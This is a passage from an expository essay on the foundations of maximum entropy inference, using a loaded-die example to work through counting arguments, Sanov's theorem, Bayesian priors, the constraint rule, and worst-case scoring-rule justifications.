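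The proposal requires more than it seems to, in two ways. First, when there are infinitely many candidate distributions, transitivity does not guarantee that numbers can represent the ranking. Someone who ranked distributions by their credence in six, and used the credence in five only to break ties, would have a transitive ranking that no assignment of single numbers reproduces, so one must also assume some continuity. Second, Skilling's strategy requires the ranking to stay the same whatever the constraint is. Suppose one learns that the loaded die has a mean of 4.5 and later learns that the credence in "four or five" should be at least 0.4. The MaxEnt solution already gives 0.405, so it remains the highest-ranked distribution and the second piece of information changes nothing. That seems reasonable, but someone who took the new information as a hint of something more about the die would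 want to change their distribution.

The ranking idea also leaves open which ranking to use. Shannon's entropy gives one, and 1 − Σ p² gives another, which puts the straight-line distribution first for the loaded die. Caticha chooses among rankings by minimal updating, the principle that beliefs should change only as far as the new information requires. This resembles the idea of adding the least information, and it also needs a way to measure change. Caticha looks for rankings that give the right answer in cases where it is already clear what should stay the same, rather than picking a measure by intuition.

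## Counting outcomes, and what an observed average tells us

Jaynes also defended MaxEnt by counting outcomes, an argument that needs neither a measure of information nor a ranking of distributions. Suppose someone has tossed the loaded die N times and reports only that the average was 4.5. Many sequences of results have that average, and for large N, nearly all of them contain the six faces in proportions close to the MaxEnt credences.

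### Sequences and frequencies

Ten tosses of a die can come out in 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 ways, and 831,204 of these sequences average 4.5. Five fours and five fives average 4.5 and can occur in 252 orders. A one, a three, two fours, three fives and three sixes also average 4.5 and can occur in 50,400 orders. If every sequence is equally likely, the second combination is 200 times as probable as the first.

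In general, if face i comes up N(i) times, the number of sequences with those counts is

W = N! / (N(1)! · N(2)! · … · N(6)!).

Stirling's formula says that log n! is approximately n log n − n when n is large. Applying it to each factorial, and using the fact that the counts add up to N, gives

log W ≈ N log N − Σ N(i) log N(i) = −N Σ f(i) log f(i) = N·H(f),

where f(i) = N(i)/N is the frequency of face i. So W grows roughly as exp(N·H(f)), and the frequencies with the most sequences behind them are the ones with the greatest Shannon entropy. Jaynes drew attention to this in 1968. Entropy enters here as the logarithm of a number of arrangements, per toss, and nobody has to decide whether it also measures ignorance.

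The approximation drops only factors that are small compared with exp(N·H). The exact W lies between exp(N·H)/(N+1)⁶ and exp(N·H), a bound that Porta Mana (2017) uses in a similar calculation in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*. For the MaxEnt frequencies and N = 1,000, exp(N·H) is about 10⁷⁰¹ and (N+1)⁶ is about 10¹⁸.

Because N multiplies the entropy, small differences in entropy become large differences in the number of sequences when N is large. Jaynes's straight-line distribution falls only 0.018 nats short of the maximum. The MaxEnt frequencies therefore have about exp(0.18) = 1.2 times as many sequences as the straight-line ones for ten tosses, and tens of millions of times as many for a thousand.

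### The concentration theorem

A single set of frequencies can be the most common and still account for a tiny share of the total. Jaynes's entropy concentration theorem deals with this by counting all the admissible sequences, meaning those that satisfy the constraint, and saying how much entropy their frequencies have. Let there be n possible outcomes and m constraints on averages, and let H(max) be the greatest entropy that the constraints allow. Then, for large N and over the admissible sequences,

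2N·(H(max) − H(f))

follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with n − m − 1 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of k squared, independent, standard normal variables.

The theorem follows from the count of sequences. For frequencies f with mean 4.5, the shortfall in entropy H(max) − H(f) equals the relative entropy D(f,p), where p is the MaxEnt solution. Close to p, D(f,p) is approximately ½ Σ (f(i) − p(i))²/p(i), so the number of sequences falls off around p like a bell curve. The falloff is in four independent directions, because six frequencies that must sum to 1 and have a fixed mean can vary in only four.

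The loaded die has 4 degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of the corresponding chi-squared distribution lies below 9.49. With N = 1,000, 95 per cent of the admissible sequences therefore have an entropy within 9.49/2,000 = 0.0047 nats of the maximum, between 1.609 and 1.614. About 95 per cent of the admissible sequences contain between 43 and 66 ones; MaxEnt gives 54 and the straight line gives 24. About two admissible sequences in ten million have an entropy as low as the straight line's.

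Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, point out that such theorems hold in the limit, without specifying how large N must be, and require the constraint to hold exactly. An average of exactly 4.5, for example, is impossible when N is odd. The paper allows a tolerance on the constraint and gives explicit values of N above which a chosen share of the sequences must lie within a chosen distance of the MaxEnt frequencies. It also gives an example of concentration at small N. Five balls can go into three bins in 243 ways, which produce 21 different sets of frequencies, and the six most even sets account for 150 of the 243 ways. This argument only counts sequences, and probabilities enter only when someone decides that the sequences are equally likely.

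### From a whole sequence to one toss

With that decision made, the result becomes a theorem in probability. Sanov's theorem, named after the Soviet mathematician Ivan Sanov, gives the chance that N independent draws from a distribution p have frequencies in some set A:

(1/N) log P(f is in A) → −min D(q,p), taken over the q in A.

By Sanov's theorem, the probability that the frequencies in N independent draws from p fall in a set A of unlikely frequencies shrinks exponentially as N grows. The rate is the smallest relative entropy to p of any member of A. For example, let p be the uniform distribution of a fair die, and let A contain the frequencies with a mean of at least 4.5. The member of A closest to p is the MaxEnt solution, whose relative entropy to p is 0.178 nats. For 100 tosses, this gives an estimate of exp(−17.8), or about two in a hundred million. The true probability is less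 than a tenth of that, because the theorem gives only the exponential rate and leaves out the factors that multiply the exponential.

There is also a conditional form. If one already knows that the frequencies satisfy a constraint, and r is the distribution satisfying it that is closest to p, then very roughly

P(f is near q, given the constraint) ≈ exp(−N·[D(q,p) − D(r,p)]).

When p is uniform, the quantity in square brackets is H(r) − H(q), which agrees with the count of sequences.

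Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved the version that concerns a single toss. Let X₁, X₂, … be independent tosses, each uniform over the faces 1 to 6. Then, as N goes to infinity through values for which 4.5N is a whole number,

P(X₁ = i, given that the first N tosses average 4.5) → exp(λi)/Z,

where λ and Z have the values found earlier for the loaded die.

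The proof uses a technique called tilting, which introduces a second, biased die whose faces have the MaxEnt probabilities. Under this die, every sequence with total 4.5N has the same probability, exp(4.5λN)/Z^N. Under the fair die, the sequences with that total are also equally probable. So given an average of 4.5, the first toss has the same probabilities for both dice. For the biased die, 4.5 is the expected average, and in a long run of tosses, learning that the average was as expected gives almost no information about any particular toss. The probabilities for the first toss therefore stay close to the MaxEnt ones.

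For small N we can work out the conditional probabilities exactly, by counting.

| Number of tosses averaging 4.5 | Probability that the first toss was 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.038, 0.075, 0.125, 0.188, 0.263, 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047, 0.077, 0.119, 0.176, 0.247, 0.334 |
| Limit (MaxEnt) | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 |

If the tosses start from some other distribution g, the limit is g(i)·exp(λi), rescaled to sum to 1. The theorem therefore covers minimum relative entropy updating as well as MaxEnt. It requires some conditions on the values the tosses can take. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of a quantity whose possible values are 0, π and 5. Because π is irrational, N draws can average exactly π only if every draw is π, so the first draw is certainly π for any N. MaxEnt with a mean of π would instead spread credence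 over all three values. Requiring only that the average lie in an interval avoids this problem.

### A short cut for a calculation

The theorem applies to a toss from the sequence whose average one knows. It assumes that the sequence is long and that all sequences were equally likely beforehand. Under these conditions, the MaxEnt distribution is a good approximation to the answer from ordinary conditioning. Cosma Shalizi's *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* concludes that the rule works as a short cut for an exact probability calculation, "not because of inductive logic". On this reading, Boltzmann's method is fundamental, and maximum entropy is a convenient approximation to its result.

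The theorems do not seem to support a stronger reading. They do not establish what to believe when their conditions fail, and a defender of a general rule needs support for those cases. Counting does explain why the rule succeeds in statistical mechanics, where N is the number of molecules and the experimenter can measure only totals. Van Campenhout and Cover add that physicists have identified the right quantities to average, so that once the average is known, the sample gives no further physical information.

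The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to the use of the concentration theorem, arguing that long-run behaviour does not justify using MaxEnt in the short run. If two tosses average 4.5, neither can be a one, because the other would have to be an eight, yet MaxEnt gives a one a probability of 0.054. The discrepancy shrinks quickly, and at ten tosses no entry in the table of exact values differs from the limit by more than 0.014.

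The objection is stronger where there is no sequence of trials, as in Hunter's version of the die problem. A horse race that will be run only once may raise the same kind of question. To apply the counting argument in such cases, one has to imagine a long series of similar trials, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms did in his defence of the rule, and treat the real case as a random member of it. This may be sensible, but it is an assumption that the theorem doesn't supply. Counting also assumes a particular list of outcomes, and a different list would give a different count.

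### The next toss

Jaynes, though, asked about the next toss, not one already in the sequence. Porta Mana calls these two questions "prediction" and "retrodiction", and observes that the literature often fails to distinguish them and that they need different principles. Counting and symmetry are enough for a toss already made, but for a further toss one needs some view about how past tosses bear on future ones.

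Equal probability for all sequences is such a view, and a very strong one, because it implies that the tosses are independent and the die is fair. The next toss then has probability 1/6 for each face, whatever the average has been. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* cites a similar example from Jaynes's last book, *Probability Theory*. The book's "poorly informed robot" gives every sequence of N coin tosses the probability 1/2^N, and no amount of evidence moves it from 1/2 for the next toss. The assumption that gives the MaxEnt answer for past tosses therefore rules out using that answer for the next one.

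Someone who thinks that the die may be biased will regard the tosses as exchangeable, which means that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. By a theorem of de Finetti's, such a person reasons as if the die had unknown long-run frequencies, with a prior distribution over what those might be. The data then update this prior by ordinary conditioning. What one should expect on the next toss depends on the prior, even after a very long run with an average of 4.5:

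| Prior over the long-run frequencies | Credences for the next toss, faces 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Certain that the die is fair | 0.167 for every face |
| All sets of frequencies equally likely | 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261, 0.342 |
| Proportional to exp(L·H), L large | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 |
| Proportional to the L-th power of the product of the frequencies, L large | 0.071, 0.085, 0.106, 0.140, 0.206, 0.392 |

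Only the third prior gives the MaxEnt credences, and it already favours frequencies with high entropy. The number L sets how strongly it favours them. Porta Mana shows that this prior leads to MaxEnt when L is large and N is much larger still. If L is much larger than N, the observed average barely changes the credences, which stay near 1/6. He does not call this a derivation of maximum entropy, because the entropy was already built into the prior. The fourth prior belongs to a family that one must use if one thinks that knowing how often a face has come up so far is enough to predict how often it will come up.

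One can also derive the MaxEnt distribution for the next toss by assuming that the average number of spots is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else about the past tosses matters for predicting new ones. The long-run frequencies must then have the exponential form, and a long run with an average of 4.5 selects the MaxEnt distribution from that family. Porta Mana finds this assumption too strong. If one later learns how many of the same N tosses were sixes, a person who regards the average as sufficient has to ignore this, whereas users of MaxEnt would add it as a new constraint.

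Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, calculated Bayesian solutions to Jaynes's problem and reported that they "depart radically" from the MaxEnt solution and are much more probable. The size of the difference depends on the prior and the length of the run. When the prior makes all sets of frequencies equally likely and the run is very long, the largest difference from MaxEnt is only about 0.02, for the five.

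### Setting the expected value equal to the average

Even with a suitable prior, Jaynes's answer depends on a long run of tosses. He took the observed average of 4.5 as the expected value of the next toss, which is the constraint rule in its usual form. For short runs, this rule gives absurd results. If someone tosses a die once and gets a six, the average is 6, and the only distribution with an expected value of 6 makes a six certain on the next toss.

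Laplace's rule of succession behaves better. It starts with all long-run frequencies equally likely, and after k heads in n tosses it gives heads the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in one toss leads to 2/3. Nine heads in ten tosses lead to 0.833, not 0.9. For a die, the corresponding credence in face i is (N(i) + 1)/(N + 6). Multiplying each credence by its number of spots and adding gives the expected value of the next toss after N tosses averaging 4.5:

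(4.5N + 21)/(N + 6).

The expected value is 3.75 after two tosses, 4.13 after ten, 4.44 after a hundred and 4.49 after a thousand. It lies between the prior mean of 3.5 and the observed average, and gets closer to the observed average as the number of tosses grows.

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, reaches a similar conclusion from inside the maximum entropy camp. "Sample averages are experimental data", he writes, and expected values are not. Suppose that we know the right distribution has the form exp(λi)/Z but don't know λ. We can then estimate λ from the tosses by Bayes' theorem, starting from a prior density π(λ). If n tosses have the average a, the most probable λ is the one for which

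expected value = a + (1/n)·d log π(λ)/dλ.

The last term is the correction that the usual constraint rule leaves out. For a bell-shaped prior on λ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, an average of 4.5 over ten tosses gives an expected value of 4.03, and the same average over a thousand tosses gives 4.49. In 1978 Jaynes defended the constraint rule with a calculation of this type, but he omitted the prior's contribution. Caticha calls Jaynes's conclusion, that we may always equate the observed average with the expected value, "doubly wrong", because the correction must be negligible and the averaged quantity must be relevant.

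Data never come with just one average, so one must decide which averages are relevant. Someone who has the list of tosses can calculate the average number of spots, the average of its square and the average of any other function, and each could serve as a constraint. If one imposes them all, the expected frequencies must equal the observed ones, and maximizing entropy adds nothing. Shalizi makes the same point about statistics generally, since the analyst usually has the individual observations, and reducing them to a few averages assumes that the rest carries no information. In Caticha's view, data alone are not enough to apply the method, because one must also know that a particular expected value is relevant. A physicist who knows that a gas is in thermal equilibrium knows that the expected energy is the relevant quantity, and can treat its numerical value as an unknown to estimate. If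 the only question is about the average of f, then f is obviously relevant, though other quantities might be too.

Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds that different rules for turning data into constraints can lead MaxEnt to very different probabilities, and he judges Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory. Suppose, for example, that we require only that the expected value lie within two standard errors of the average, where the standard error is 1.708/√N, its value for a fair die. After ten tosses averaging 4.5, this allows any value from 3.42 up, which includes 3.5, so MaxEnt gives the uniform distribution and a credence of 0.167 in a six. After a thousand tosses with the same average, the lowest value allowed is 4.39, and the credence in a six is about 0.32. The usual rule gives 0.347 in both cases. Neither rule follows from the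 principle of maximum entropy, which applies only once a constraint is given.

A further difficulty arises for quantities with two separate clusters of likely values. Shalizi mentions models of random graphs in which the expected number of links lies between two peaks and is itself very improbable. Matching the expected value to the observed one, as the rule requires, can then produce a model that would almost never have generated the observation. For a single die, and for most quantities with a single peak, matching the two looks natural, which is probably why people so rarely defend the rule.

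### The three-sided die

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, found a case in which MaxEnt and Bayesian updating disagree sharply even for a very long run. A die with three faces, showing 1, 2 and 3 spots, came from a novelty shop, so there is no reason to think it fair. A friend has tossed it many times and reports only that the average was 2. The uniform distribution has mean 2, so MaxEnt gives each face probability 1/3.

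An average of 2 means that there were as many ones as threes, so the long-run frequencies have the form (x, 1 − 2x, x), where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Neapolitan and Jiang treat all these values of x as equally likely. The average value of x is then 0.25, which gives credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in a one, a two and a three. They also find this intuitively appealing, because the frequency of twos could be as high as 1 while the others cannot exceed 0.5, so one might be inclined to bet on a two. They reach the same figures, as N grows, by updating on N tosses and assuming that all the combinations of counts with average 2 are equally probable. If one starts as if one had already seen each face once, the credence in a two is (1 + N/2)/(N + 3), which is 0.46 for N = 10 and tends to 0.5.

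Their assumption of equally probable counts fits only a person who started out considering all sets of frequencies equally likely. Their own example for a die from a reputable shop is a prior equivalent to having seen each face fifty times, and someone with that prior would end with a credence of 50/149 = 0.336 in a two. This result agrees with their conclusion that MaxEnt suits the reputable shop's die but not the novelty shop's.

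David Miller and Hossein Soleimani replied with the counting argument in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2015). The frequencies (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of entropy, and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) have 1.5. About 2^(0.08N) times as many sequences produce the first set as the second, a factor of more than 10²⁴ for N = 1,000. They argue that the only real assumption is that sequences are equally likely, and that treating all values of x alike adds a constraint the evidence does not support. If (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) were correct, they say, a further measurement would reveal it. Its average squared number of spots is 4.5, against 4.67 for the uniform distribution, and MaxEnt returns exactly (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) when the average of 4.5 is added as a constraint.

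They also object to the Bayesian calculation itself. By the law of large numbers, the frequencies approach the true probabilities as N grows, which seems to them incompatible with all combinations of counts being equally likely. But the law holds whatever the true probabilities are. If we don't know them, and regard a whole range of them as equally likely, the frequencies we expect to see remain spread over the same range.

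The "only real assumption", that every sequence is equally likely, is harder to defend. For ten tosses of a die known to be fair, a run of ten twos has a probability of 1 in 59,049, the same as any other sequence. If all sets of frequencies are equally likely instead, the run has a probability of 1 in 66, because the die might be one that nearly always lands on two. A person who knows nothing about the novelty-shop die has no reason to accept the first figure. The assumption also implies that the next toss has probability 1/3 for each face, whatever the friend reports. This matches MaxEnt when the average is 2, but when the average is 2.5, MaxEnt gives faces 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

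In *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Miller and Soleimani concede that the treatment of averages is an open problem. Users of maximum entropy normally estimate expected values from samples, and the solution can overfit a small sample. The constraints in one problem may also come from samples of different sizes. For a die, an estimate of the mean uses every toss, but an estimate of the probability of a six, given a toss of at least three, uses only the tosses that meet that condition. They mention earlier work that relaxes the constraints to allow for sampling error, but say that a principled method for constraints of unequal accuracy is still missing.

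## Protection against the worst case

The counting argument needs a long run of tosses, but statistical decision theory gives a reason to maximise entropy that applies to a single toss. Suppose a forecaster announces credences q for the six faces and receives a penalty of −log q(i), called the logarithmic loss, if face i comes up. The loss is 0.693 nats if the forecaster gave that face a credence of 0.5, 2.303 nats if 0.1, and infinite if zero. The forecaster knows only that the die has some true distribution p with a mean of 4.5. The MaxEnt credences are then the safest forecast, because their worst-case expected loss over all such p is lower than that of any other forecast.

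The proof has two steps. Write m for the MaxEnt solution. Since m(i) = exp(λi)/Z, the loss on face i is

−log m(i) = log Z − λi = 3.283 − 0.371i,

which falls in equal steps from 2.912 for a one to 1.057 for a six. As in Strimmer's argument, its average depends only on the mean of i, so the expected loss is 3.283 − 0.371 × 4.5 = 1.614 nats for every p with mean 4.5. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, gives (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614. A die that shows only ones and sixes gives 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057 = 1.614.

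Now take any other forecast q. Whatever p is, the expected loss of q is

−Σ p(i) log q(i) = H(p) + D(p,q).

Since m has mean 4.5, it may be the true distribution. If it is, q has an expected loss of 1.614 + D(m,q), which is more than 1.614, so every rival to m does worse in at least one admissible case. The uniform forecast, for example, always has a loss of 1.792, so its D(m,q) is 0.178.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give this proof for any number of expected-value constraints. They point out that the best forecast satisfies the constraints even though the forecaster is free to announce credences that violate them.

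The result goes back at least to Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, who described a game between an observer and an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature picks any distribution consistent with what the observer knows. The observer picks a code for reporting outcomes, and pays its average length. A code that suits credences q uses −log₂ q(i) binary digits for face i, so the penalty is the logarithmic loss in bits. The MaxEnt code costs 2.328 bits per toss against 2.585 for a code that treats all faces alike. (Single code words have whole-number lengths, but coding long blocks of tosses comes as close to these figures as one likes.)

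The same penalty also determines how fast a gambler's wealth grows. Suppose a bookmaker pays six times the stake on the winning face, and a gambler divides all his money among the faces in the proportions q. A toss that lands on i multiplies his wealth by 6q(i), so the logarithm of his wealth rises by log 6 minus the penalty. With the MaxEnt proportions, his long-run growth is about 19.5 per cent a toss, whichever admissible p is true. With Jaynes's straight-line credences, it could be anything from 33 per cent growth to a 14 per cent decline.

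When the evidence gives only a bound, the guarantee is an upper limit on expected loss. If the mean is at least 4.5, the MaxEnt forecast is unchanged, and its expected loss is 1.614 when the mean is 4.5 and 1.428 when the mean is 5. The guarantee also requires the admissible distributions to form a convex set. The earlier coin, whose probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, does not meet this condition. Maximising entropy cannot choose between the two options, and picking the wrong one gives an expected loss of 1.332. The safest forecast is 0.5, which is neither option and has an expected loss of 0.693 in both cases.

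In a second game of Topsøe's, the observer starts with a reference code and tries to improve on it. If the reference code represents the prior, the safest choice is the minimum relative entropy posterior. Someone who began with credence 0.5 in the one and 0.1 in each other face can guarantee an expected saving of 0.549 nats over keeping those credences. Without the reference code, the prior plays no part, and the same person would have to adopt the MaxEnt solution. The argument therefore supports minimum relative entropy updating only for someone who measures success as improvement on the prior.

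### Other penalties

The best-known alternative to the logarithmic loss is the Brier score, the squared-error penalty that de Finetti used, here added up over the six faces. Its expected value under p is

1 + Σ q(i)² − 2 Σ p(i)q(i).

If q(i) is a straight-line function of i, the last sum depends only on the mean of p, so the expected score is the same for every admissible p. The safest forecast for the loaded die is then Jaynes's straight line, which gives a six a probability of 0.310, compared with 0.347 under MaxEnt. The ranges below cover all distributions with mean 4.5.

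| Forecast | Expected logarithmic loss (nats) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.792 | 0.833 |
| MaxEnt | 1.614 | 0.709 to 0.823 |
| Straight line | 1.505 to 1.942 | 0.776 |
| Half on 4, half on 5 | 0.693 to infinite | 0.5 to 1.5 |

A cruder penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Among dice with mean 4.5, the hardest to guess shows three, four, five and six equally often, because every other such die has a face with probability above 0.25. Guessing three, four, five and six at random with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively is right at least a quarter of the time for any die with that mean.

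Grünwald and Dawid put all these cases into one theory. Each penalty has its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows p. The logarithmic loss gives Shannon entropy, the Brier score gives 1 − Σ p(i)², and the guessing game gives 1 minus the largest probability. Under broad conditions, the action with the smallest worst-case loss is the best action for the distribution that maximises that penalty's entropy. Guarding against the worst case is therefore not enough to favour Shannon entropy, and the case for MaxEnt depends on the choice of penalty.

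One argument for the logarithm comes from Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*. People usually form beliefs without knowing what decisions those beliefs will guide, so they need a default penalty. Landes and Williamson ask four things of it:

- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The cost rises as credence in the truth falls.
- The cost depends only on the credence in the proposition that turned out true.
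- The costs of two independent propositions add up.

If f(x) is the penalty for having given credence x to a truth, the last requirement gives f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only solutions that meet the other requirements are positive multiples of −log x. Hunter used the same functional equation for the information in an event, so someone who doubted that step can also doubt this one.

The third requirement, locality, is that the loss depends only on the credence given to the outcome that occurred. This excludes the Brier score. Suppose a die lands on six, and two forecasters both gave six a credence of 0.5. The first put the remaining 0.5 on a one, and the second spread it equally over the other five faces. Their logarithmic losses are equal, but their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.3. A supporter of the Brier score may think the first forecaster deserves the higher penalty for backing one wrong face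 so heavily. Landes and Williamson can reply that they are measuring only the loss attributable to the six. With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only local score that is also strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credences.

The logarithmic score also protects against ruling out outcomes without evidence. If the die's mean were 5, the safest forecast under the Brier score would be 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for faces one to six. This assigns zero probability to a one or a two, though a die with mean 5 can show either. MaxEnt assigns them 0.021 and 0.039, because a zero would risk an infinite loss under the logarithmic score.

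*Accuracy and Calibration*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that every strictly proper score supports both the probability axioms and Bayes's rule. MaxEnt needs one particular score, so its justification along these lines is more fragile than theirs.

### Three norms from one argument

Landes and Williamson use the logarithmic loss to defend objective Bayesianism, the view that rational credences must obey the probability axioms, fit the evidence about physical probabilities (chances), and otherwise equivocate, which means treating the basic possibilities as evenly as the evidence allows. Landes and Williamson derive all three norms by minimising worst-case expected loss, whereas philosophers had usually defended each norm with a different argument about losses.

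Landes and Williamson begin with a person who attaches any non-negative numbers to propositions. They rescale these numbers so that no partition sums to more than 1 and at least one sums to exactly 1. Suppose the person has 0.1 in "one", 0.1 in "two", 0.3 in "one or two" and 0.7 in "three or more". The partition into "one", "two" and "three or more" sums to only 0.9. Under the logarithmic loss, adding the missing 0.1 to any of the three would reduce the person's loss if that one were true, and would not increase it if another were. Landes and Williamson score the person on many partitions at once, and prove that the beliefs that best protect against the worst case are probabilities, lie in the set that the evidence allows, and have the greatest entropy in a generalised sense.

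Much of this depends on the rescaling. The logarithmic loss penalises low credence in truths but not high credence in falsehoods, so without rescaling, a person who fully believed every proposition, contradictions included, would incur no loss. Landes and Williamson describe the scale of belief as a matter of convention, and on their scale this person has credence 1/6 in everything about the die, even in "it will land on some face". But a rule that requires credences to share a fixed total already contains a good part of the probability norm, so a critic who doubts that norm could refuse the rescaling.

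The generalised entropy is also not quite Shannon's, which looks at only the finest partition. In one of their examples, four possibilities numbered 1 to 4 have a mean of 1.7. Shannon entropy gives the first a credence of 0.549, while an entropy that weights every partition equally gives it 0.533. Landes and Williamson can bring the general solution as close to MaxEnt as they like by shrinking the weight of the other partitions. They conclude that MaxEnt is permissible, because the norm requires beliefs to be only sufficiently equivocal. Their reason for preferring it is that adding an unrelated proposition to the language leaves the MaxEnt credences alone, whereas the equal-weights answer moves from 0.533 to 0.530. (The choice of basic possibilities still matters in other ways.)

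Later work changed the interpretation more than the mathematics. In 2013 Landes and Williamson suggested reading the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy. They thought this might make the conclusion firmer, since the logarithm would no longer stand in for unknown practical losses. The conditions on such a measure are in dispute. The philosopher James Joyce required that a half-and-half mixture of two different but equally inaccurate sets of credences always be less inaccurate than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* objects that his reasoning shows only that the mixture cannot be more inaccurate than either.

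Williamson (2018) argues in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference* that equivocation goes beyond the evidence, and that purely epistemic considerations can at most require people to conform to the evidence. In the die problem, every distribution with mean 4.5 conforms to the evidence, so on his view the reason to prefer the MaxEnt distribution must be practical.

The other development is the extension to languages that can describe infinitely many things, which underlies the inductive logic in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2022). If "everything is red" has probability 0.7, this logic gives "the first object is red" probability 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3. Williamson's 2024 survey states the worst-case theorem only for evidence equivalent to constraints on sentences without "all"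 or "some", which excludes this example. The survey also returns to separate arguments, and defends the probability axioms by showing that anyone who violates them can face a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

All these versions assume that the die has a true distribution p and that the constraint is a fact about it. Williamson takes expectations over chances because chances estimate actual losses better than one's own credences do, and because we often have evidence about them. He notes that Jaynes rejected physical probabilities, so Jaynes could not have used this argument as it stands. The argument also does not cover cases where "the expected value is 4.5" describes only someone's opinion.

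### Why guard against the worst case?

Nature does not choose p to make prediction hard. Someone with a prior over the possible values of p can average them, and under any strictly proper score that average is the forecast with the lowest expected loss. For the loaded die this makes little difference. Treating all admissible long-run frequencies as equally likely gives credences that reduce the average loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with MaxEnt and raise the worst-case loss by at most about 0.06 nats.

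The difference is larger for the three-sided die with an average of 2. The uniform MaxEnt forecast always has a loss of 1.099 nats. Neapolitan and Jiang's forecast of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has an expected loss of 0.693 if the die always shows a two and 1.386 if it never does. Its expected loss is lower than MaxEnt's when twos make up more than 41.5 per cent of tosses. On their assumption that all admissible frequencies are equally likely, its average loss is 1.040. A cautious person who chooses MaxEnt therefore accepts an average loss 0.059 nats higher to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.287.

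A defender of MaxEnt will object that if the evidence supports the prior over p, the prior belongs among the constraints, and if not, the prior is arbitrary. The Bayesian can answer that the MaxEnt forecast is also the one a forecaster would make if certain that p was the least predictable admissible distribution, and that there is little reason to be certain of that. Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral, and warn that all minimax approaches have problems of their own.

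A cautious forecaster could minimise the worst-case regret instead of the worst-case expected loss. The regret, D(p,q), is the expected loss beyond H(p), which even a forecaster who knew p would lose. Grünwald and Dawid consider minimising regret more natural in many statistical problems. For the three-sided die, the regret is largest either when the die always shows a two or when it shows only ones and threes. The forecast 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 has a regret of 0.693 in both cases, and any change to it raises the regret in at least one of them. The uniform forecast has a regret of 1.099 if the die always shows a two. So minimising the worst-case regret gives exactly Neapolitan and Jiang's answer, without a prior over p.

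Vangala (2025), in *Bayesimax Theory*, changes the game in another way, in order to choose priors for statistical analysis. A player sees some data and then announces a prior, and the penalty depends on the posterior that this prior yields. Bayesians do best by announcing the prior they really hold. The minimax solution is the prior that leaves the most uncertainty, on average, after the data have come in:

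H(Θ|X) = H(Θ) − I(Θ;X),

where Θ is the unknown quantity and X the data. MaxEnt priors maximise H(Θ) alone and ignore how much the data will reveal. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, A, B or C, and a test detects C infallibly but cannot tell A from B. MaxEnt gives each fault 1/3, which leaves 0.462 nats of uncertainty after the test. Vangala's criterion gives A and B 1/2 each and C nothing, which leaves 0.693. As a description of what someone believes about the machine before testing it, this would be strange.

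### Why settle on one distribution?

Defenders of imprecise probability would keep every distribution with mean 4.5, so their credence in a six would be the whole range from 0 to 0.7. The minimax theorem does not refute them, because the game requires the player to announce a single q. Landes and Williamson likewise assume from the start that a single number measures the strength of a belief.

Landes and Williamson reply that people still have to choose how to act, and different members of the set often recommend different acts. They quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that about some matters "we simply do not know", but that the need to act makes us behave as if we had calculated probabilities. Someone could therefore keep the whole set as a state of belief and use its MaxEnt member to make decisions. Landes and Williamson regard this as formally equivalent to their own view.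 Williamson adds in his 2024 survey that the imprecise approach is often too weak, since it frequently allows no stronger conclusion than that a probability lies between 0 and 1.

However, MaxEnt credences do not protect against the worst case in every decision based on them. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 on a six costs 30p. Someone with the MaxEnt credence of 0.347 expects to gain 4.7p and buys it. If the die shows only fours and fives, every such ticket loses 30p. Someone who applied the worst-case rule to the bet itself would decline it, as would a cautious person who kept the whole set of distributions. Landes and Williamson accept that someone who knows the true losses should arguably guard against those instead of the logarithmic ones. Their case for a single distribution is therefore strongest when people must settle their credences before they know what they will use them for.

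## Shore and Johnson's derivation from consistency

The worst-case argument leads to MaxEnt only if one accepts the logarithmic loss, and the argument from least information similarly depends on Shannon's measure. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, published a derivation in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* that does not depend on choosing such a measure in advance. They place requirements on the method of inference itself, based on the principle that if someone can take the same information into account in two ways, both should lead to the same posterior. They assume that the method works by minimising some function, and prove that only minimum relative entropy updating meets four requirements of this kind.

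### The four axioms

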